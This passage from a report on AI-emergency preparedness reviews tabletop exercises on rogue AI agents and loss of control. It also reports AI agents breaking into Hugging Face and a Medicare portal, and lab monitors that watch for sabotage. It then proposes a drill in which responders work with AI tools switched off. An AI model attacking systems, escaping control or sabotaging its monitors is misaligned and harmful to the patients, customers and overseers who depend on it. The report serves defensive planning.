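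Most firms don't seem to use AI where its loss would immediately stop payments. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as starting payments or trading. Operations and IT had the largest share of AI systems, at about 31%. Some of those systems may help staff fix technical failures, so a bank should check whether its repair team would lose them in the same outage.

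Neither DIGIT nor Wraight gives a figure for how many firms have a working fallback. The closest evidence is discouraging, as only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they get from outside, compared with 77% for those they built themselves. In addition, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A contract may get a bank compensation after an outage, but the bank still needs a way to check payments for fraud during the outage. Firms also expect the problem to grow, with 40% rating critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now and 63% expecting it to be one within one to three years.

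Regulators now directly oversee four suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical to the financial system: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, so this oversight would more likely cover a failure in the cloud services that run their models than a fault in the models themselves. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, and the Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 resilience test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

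## Tabletop exercises and a drill with AI tools switched off

The Bank of England's 2027 test is one of several attempts to rehearse an AI emergency. Most so far have been tabletop exercises, which have exposed serious gaps in governments' plans. They show much less about whether a lab and its customers could respond without AI, because the players only talk through the response. In a drill, people make the calls and search the logs while someone times them.

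### Who has rehearsed an AI emergency

CISA's AI playbook draws on two tabletop exercises held in 2024. In June, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system. The second, in September, set the incident in the financial sector. Both are now mainly of historical interest because they came two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal.

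CISA also ran Cyber Storm IX, a national cyber exercise, in spring 2024. The scenario centred on cloud services and the food and agriculture sector, so it is of limited use for AI. The format is more useful because players in Cyber Storm exercises take part from their own workplaces, where they have to find their real colleagues and phone numbers.

Three later exercises dealt with AI emergencies more directly. The research organisation RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). RAND's European arm then worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila on sessions for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to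 the Unknown* (2025) describes the third, a loss-of-control simulation.

| Exercise | Players | Scenario | Length | Did players lose AI tools or normal channels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs from spring 2025 | 11 to 14 in each run, 50 in all, playing the US president's security advisers | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents did it | Two hours each | None reported |
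| RAND Europe, three sessions, published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each session, playing cabinet members | Criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the government, for cyberattacks. Then an equally capable open-weight model appears with few safeguards | Two rounds; no duration given | None reported |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Participants at a workshop in Washington, playing US agencies and foreign governments; no number given | Unclear intelligence suggests a loss of control at a frontier lab, followed by signs of foreign interference | No duration given | None reported |

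Robot Insurgency is part of a much larger series. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 people playing for two hours in each run. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI held a longer, full-day exercise, which became CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### Where the exercises agree

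The European officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. In Washington, participant Peter Huang concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and he doubted that anyone could write one plan to cover them all. He is probably right, but most AI emergencies would need the same commander, phone list and first notice.

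The Robot Insurgency players had trouble choosing a response before they knew who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but to get China's help locking down networks if it was a rogue AI agent, and they thought it would be very difficult to do both. They found some actions worth taking in either case, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

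A lab can make a similar list for its own first hour. At 9:10 in the invented case, it is right to cancel the agents' keys, save the logs and warn the hospital, whether or not an attacker is directing the agents. Isolating a data centre needs more thought, because it could leave everyone trying to help without AI tools.

Governments in the European sessions also had to rely on what the developer chose to share, because they had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves. The developer had reasons to play down the danger. The officials thought public funding and government contracts could give them leverage to demand more information. But this government had also backed FlowGPT's developer with public money, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. A government in that position might hesitate to order a suspension even when it had the facts.

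Players in the US runs similarly said that the government might need the labs' help to analyse a rogue model, because most AI talent works in the private sector. The Institute for Security and Technology's account mentions the problem of verifying intelligence about a lab, but not what the lab itself disclosed. The evidence about reliance on developers therefore comes from two of the three exercises, both run by RAND.

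The European officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. That supports a first notice that tells a hospital what to disconnect. Players in two of the US runs wanted a plan for addressing the public but couldn't agree on what to ask of people. Some suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

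In every US run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted a plan for developing and deploying defensive AI quickly while under attack. That may well be right over several months, but on the first morning it could create a circular dependency unless the defenders have a model that the incident hasn't affected.

### Whether anyone switched the AI off

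The accounts of these three exercises don't mention organisers taking away players' AI tools or normal channels, and neither do CISA's public descriptions of its two AI exercises. An organiser may have done so without recording it, but a planner can't learn anything from that. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the players had any AI tools, and they may not have needed them in a two-hour discussion.

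In one Robot Insurgency run, players pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and they asked for a secure alternative. They could raise this easily because they were all in the same facilitated discussion.

Financial exercises have gone further with this kind of scenario. According to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026), firms' plans failed against a simulated assault on cables and satellites. In the United States, the November 2025 exercise Quantum Dawn VIII combined a hurricane, a transatlantic cable cut, a market infrastructure outage and a cyberattack. Mondo Visione's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VIII Exercise Tests Readiness For Polycrisis Incidents* (2026) reports that the exercise stretched resources thin. A firm that has planned for a cut cable has part of a plan for losing AI,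 since both require other ways to reach people.

### What the labs rehearse

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that they expect the event to be a large cyberattack that cuts access to banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning includes searching for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before they write new laws.

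It is sensible for a company to prepare for this, and a lab may have good technical drills that it keeps private. But the scenario should worry the labs' engineers as much as their lobbyists, because a cyberattack that cuts internet access could also cut a lab off from its staff, its cloud host and the customers it needs to warn. Many people in the industry told Axios they expect a major event within six to 12 months, which leaves labs little time to find problems such as an incorrect phone list.

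OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". It didn't say whether they do this without its models. Anthropic declined to comment. Z.ai has reported a live drill but gave no details.

Labs also test their monitoring software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic is focusing on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring is useful, but someone still has to receive the alert, decide what it means and stop the right system, and a drill can test those steps cheaply.

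### The Bank of England's two exercises

According to Business Quarter, the Bank is due to examine in December 2026 how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. This is probably the official exercise closest to an AI provider failing, because it tests organisations that can't give each other orders. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers also approved tabletop drills on frontier AI in October.

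In 2027, the Bank of England will run the next round of its resilience stress test, which will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability and how firms would restore their services. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the test as voluntary and exploratory, and says that the Bank invites the most important firms in rotation. In the 2024 round, firms estimated the effects of a hypothetical disruption, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. If the 2027 round works the same way, a bank could complete it without switching anything off.

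Earlier rounds still have lessons for AI. The 2022 test used the scenario of a fault that corrupted payment data, which resembles a model that still runs but can't be trusted. It found that firms should plan ways to reduce the harm, such as giving customers credit, as well as another way to make payments. The 2026 round covers the loss of a cloud provider, and the Bank expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. An industry-wide simulation in October used a similar scenario.

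The Bank could make the 2027 test much more useful by requiring firms to respond without AI. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. An AI lab suspending its main model because of a fault would be one such shutdown, and the firms' repair teams might be using that model.

The Bank of England (2024) describes an exercise that rehearsed a total shutdown and restart of the UK financial sector. In another exercise, in 2018, players worked remotely and met on incident conference calls, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise*. After the live day, they explained in writing how they would handle a long outage at a major bank. An AI drill could copy this format, since people would have to coordinate by phone and would have little time to polish their answers.

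### What a discussion can and cannot show

Discussion exercises are good at finding disagreements about authority. In a morning, organisers can learn that two officials each expect to order the shutdown, or that neither does. RAND kept its exercise to two hours, with no preparation, so that it could repeat it with many kinds of people. That makes sense when nobody knows yet what an AI crisis would look like.

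The groups are small, though, and the organisers choose them. Of the 50 Robot Insurgency players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The third run had 11 analysts and one person with government experience. RAND also invited people who had shown an interest in AI or whom other invitees had recommended. Such a group may be better informed than a real cabinet and may take the danger more seriously.

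Players in a tabletop exercise also don't have to carry out their decisions, deal with the consequences, or cope with practical problems such as a dead phone battery. They can recommend shutting down every compromised system without an engineer having to find those systems or a hospital having to manage without them.

The organisers of a tabletop exercise usually write its findings too. RAND analysts took the notes, picked out the key issues and made small changes to the scenario between runs. They were also looking for the capabilities and playbooks that players wanted, so it isn't surprising that they found a long list of both. The list may still be right. As a better test, Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied, to see whether the players do better.

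A lab can roughly measure how much people depend on AI by having them complete a set of tasks with it one week and a similar set without it the next, then comparing the results.

### Setting up a half-day drill

This proposed exercise is for the invented lab, the hospital, a bank and a regulator. It runs from 8:30 to 12:30, with two and a half hours of play in the middle. Eight people play at the lab and four at each of the other organisations, all from their normal workplaces. Three controllers run the script and five observers record what happens. The exercise takes 112 hours of staff time on the day, plus preparation.

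The controllers need a copy of the lab's logs that uses invented customers. They plant 40 harmful edits among 2,000 entries so they can count how many the players miss. Asking players to describe how they would search the logs would reveal far less.

These rules cover the withdrawal of AI:

- **Block the players, not the service.** Controllers suspend the players' access to AI tools. Everyone else keeps theirs.
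- **Do it in two steps.** The lab's own models go at the start and every other provider's models go 75 minutes later. This shows whether a rival model works as a fallback and then what happens without it.
- **Use the dependency map.** The block covers chat assistants, coding agents, automated code reviewers, translation, and the AI summaries and search inside other products. Players also agree not to use AI on their own phones.
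- **Leave ordinary software alone.** Text search, spreadsheets and alarms with fixed limits still work.
- **Record every slip.** A player who reaches for a blocked tool tells the observer, who writes it down without criticism. A tool that isn't on the map goes onto it.
- **Keep live work out.** Nobody plays while responsible for patients, real payments or the lab's running service.
- **Mark every message.** Each call and email starts with the word "exercise", and players contact only people who know that a drill is taking place.
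- **Agree how to stop.** Anyone can end the drill by saying "real emergency". Two controllers can restore access, and they test this before play begins.

The regulator should agree in writing not to use a poor result as grounds for a penalty. Otherwise the lab will send its best people, rehearse them the day before and learn very little. The agreement should also say that the regulator can't promise to ignore any real breach of the law it finds.

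### The script

Players know the date of the drill and the rules, but not the events.

| Time | What happens | What a good response looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | An alert tells the lab's on-call engineer that agents are changing customers' records. Controllers block the lab's models for all players | One person takes command, and engineers cancel the test agents' keys |
| 9:20 | A "nurse" phones the hospital's IT desk about a strange dose on a medication list | The hospital disconnects the agents and calls the lab, without waiting for a notice |
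| 9:35 | The company login stops working for the lab's players | They move to the next channel in their PACE plan |
| 9:50 | Unchecked payments at the bank reach their limit. The regulator's director asks for a one-page summary | The bank starts its fixed rule and asks whether the lab stopped the model deliberately. The regulator writes the summary by hand |
| 10:10 | A caller who claims to be the incident commander asks the hospital to reconnect the agents | The hospital refuses and calls back on its printed number |
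| 10:25 | Controllers block every other provider's models | Players continue with ordinary software, phones and paper |
| 10:45 | A "reporter" asks all four organisations whether the fault harmed any patients | They give the same confirmed facts and say what they don't know |
| 11:10 | A new log file shows that the changes began on Monday, a day earlier than the lab had said | The lab corrects its notice, and the customers check Monday's records |

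Play ends at 11:40, and everyone joins a call to compare what they saw while they still remember it. The 11:10 event matters more than it may seem, because labs will get things wrong in their first notice, and a correction that reaches the bank but not the hospital could leave a whole day of records unchecked.

A second drill should use different events, or the players will just remember the answers. Controllers could send the incident commander home at 9:40 to test the handover, or make the hospital's contact unreachable.

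### What the observers do

One observer sits with each of the four organisations, and a fifth compares the organisations' statements. The lab's observer should come from outside the lab, so that the company isn't assessing itself. The observers set their clocks to the same time before the exercise begins.

Observers record times and exact words, and don't help. If an engineer spends 12 minutes looking for a phone number that the observer can see on the wall, the observer records the delay without pointing to the number. Observers also keep a copy of every message that leaves the organisation. They note when people are waiting and for whom, which often explains a delay better than the players' own accounts.

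The players have 12 tasks between them:

- **Lab:** cancel the agents' keys, find the planted edits, write the first notice, get it translated, and phone in a report to the regulator.
- **Hospital:** disconnect the agents, check 30 invented medication lists, and reach a telephone interpreter.
- **Bank:** start the fixed rule for large payments, and review 20 held payments by hand.
- **Regulator:** write the director's summary, and find five facts in 5,000 lines of agent logs.

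Three of these tasks affect safety directly: cancelling the keys, disconnecting the agents and checking the medication lists. A team shouldn't be able to make up for missing one of them by writing a good summary.

### Five measures and their pass marks

The lab's observer counts the **minutes to a named commander**, starting at 9:10. Every few minutes, the observer asks two people in different teams who is in charge. The count stops only when both give the same name and that person agrees, even if an organisation chart already names someone.

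The lab measures the share of contacts it can reach by calling 20 people on its printed list, including customers, the regulator and the cloud host. A contact counts as reached only if the lab speaks with that person or their deputy.

**Minutes to a verified first notice.** This clock also starts at 9:10, and it stops when the two customers and the regulator have all received the notice and confirmed that it's real. The three times aren't averaged, because an average would hide a hospital that heard nothing.

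A task counts as finished unaided if the players complete it correctly, without AI, before play ends. If they complete a task with a rival model before 10:25, observers record the help separately and the players repeat a short sample by hand. The log search counts as finished if the players find at least 36 of the 40 planted edits.

Observers count **conflicting statements**, meaning pairs of statements from any of the four organisations that can't both be true and that nobody corrects within 15 minutes. Participants have a good reason to say "We don't know yet", because it doesn't conflict with any other statement.

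No exercise has produced data for setting pass marks, so the ones below are starting points for debate. The 10-minute limit for naming a commander is strict because other decisions must wait until someone is in command. A team could otherwise spend much of OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alert on finding out who is in charge. The 30-minute limit for sending the notice matches the US limit for phone companies' 911 warnings.

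### A completed result sheet

The results below are illustrative. They come from an invented drill on Tuesday, 12 January 2027.

| Measure | Proposed pass mark | Result | What happened | Repair, owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named commander | 10 minutes | 14 minutes: miss | Two directors each thought the other was in charge | Head of operations publishes a rota with one commander and one deputy per shift, by 15 January |
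| Contacts reached | 18 of 20 within 30 minutes | 15 of 20: miss | Three numbers were wrong and two people didn't answer | Duty manager corrects the list and adds deputies, by 19 January |
| Verified first notice | 30 minutes | 47 minutes: miss | The notice went out at 9:31, but the bank had an old call-back number and couldn't verify it until 9:57 | Bank's continuity manager replaces the printed lists, by 15 January |
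| Tasks finished unaided | 10 of 12, including all three safety tasks | 10 of 12, including all three: pass | The log search found 31 of 40 edits, and nobody could translate the notice | Database engineer writes and tests standard log queries, by 12 February; head of communications finds two translators, by 26 February |
| Conflicting statements | None | One: miss | The hospital told the "reporter" that no records had changed, although the lab had said some had | Hospital press officer gets the lab's situation reports directly, by 22 January |

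Four of the five results were misses, but most of the problems are easy to fix. The lab wrote its notice in 21 minutes, and the bank lost another 26 minutes because of one out-of-date phone number, which new AI tools would not have fixed.

The team met the mark for unaided tasks but missed nine harmful edits, any of which could be a wrong dose in a real hospital, so a lab should fix every failed task, whatever the total score. The observers' list of slips can also show what to fix. If players reached for a blocked tool 23 times and four of those tools were missing from the dependency map, the map's owner should add them within a week.

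A repair has to change something another person can check, such as "replace the printed lists at the bank by 15 January". "Improve communication with customers" has no obvious finish. Each repair needs one owner, because two owners can easily repeat the mistake of the two directors. If a repair misses its deadline, the executive responsible for emergency shutdowns should either provide the time and money or sign a note accepting the risk.

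The lab then tests each repair separately, which takes far less time than another full drill, and keeps the repair open until it passes. Someone can phone the commander's number at 3am one night in late January and see who answers. A different engineer can run the new log queries on a fresh set of planted edits.

Passing one drill is weak evidence that a lab is prepared. A lab that can name a commander within ten minutes on only 70% of mornings would probably pass a single morning drill, and it would pass three in a row about a third of the time. A failure can be more informative because it often reveals a specific wrong number or missing permission. The lab should repeat the drill with different people and at different hours, and be wary of comparing its score with another lab's unless both used the same script.

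### The objection that switching off AI is dangerous

The best argument against the drill is that it could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A hospital may rely on AI to translate for patients, and switching it off could lead to a misunderstanding about consent. Players are also away from their normal jobs, so the best engineers might be busy with the drill when a real incident happens. An attacker who knew the date might attack that day. A mistake by the controllers could also block access for people who aren't playing.

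These are good reasons to limit the drill, and its rules deal with most of them. The wards keep their tools because only the players lose access. All the records are invented. The lab keeps a separate team on duty for real incidents. The controllers check that they can restore access before they remove it, and they should postpone the drill if a ward is short of staff or a real outage has begun.

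Financial regulators have accepted a limited risk of this kind. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* covers CBEST, a programme in which security testers imitate real attackers on firms' live systems under agreed constraints. A drill that blocks 20 people's AI accounts for a morning should be much less dangerous.

These limits make the drill less realistic, because players with invented patients and a protected morning will work under less strain than nurses on a full ward. After passing the smaller drill, a customer could withdraw AI from one low-risk process, such as drafting routine letters, for an hour while experienced staff stand by. It could later try a busier process at a quiet time. Some tools should never be part of a live test, because the harm from a slow response would be too serious.

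A customer that still thinks planned withdrawal is too risky can use the outages it will have anyway. Staff can keep the observers' sheet by the phone and record how long they took to notice the outage, whom they reached and which tasks they finished by hand. The results will be messier than a drill's, but they will come from a real workload. Staff shouldn't delay care or a repair to fill in the sheet. They can add missing times from call records afterwards.
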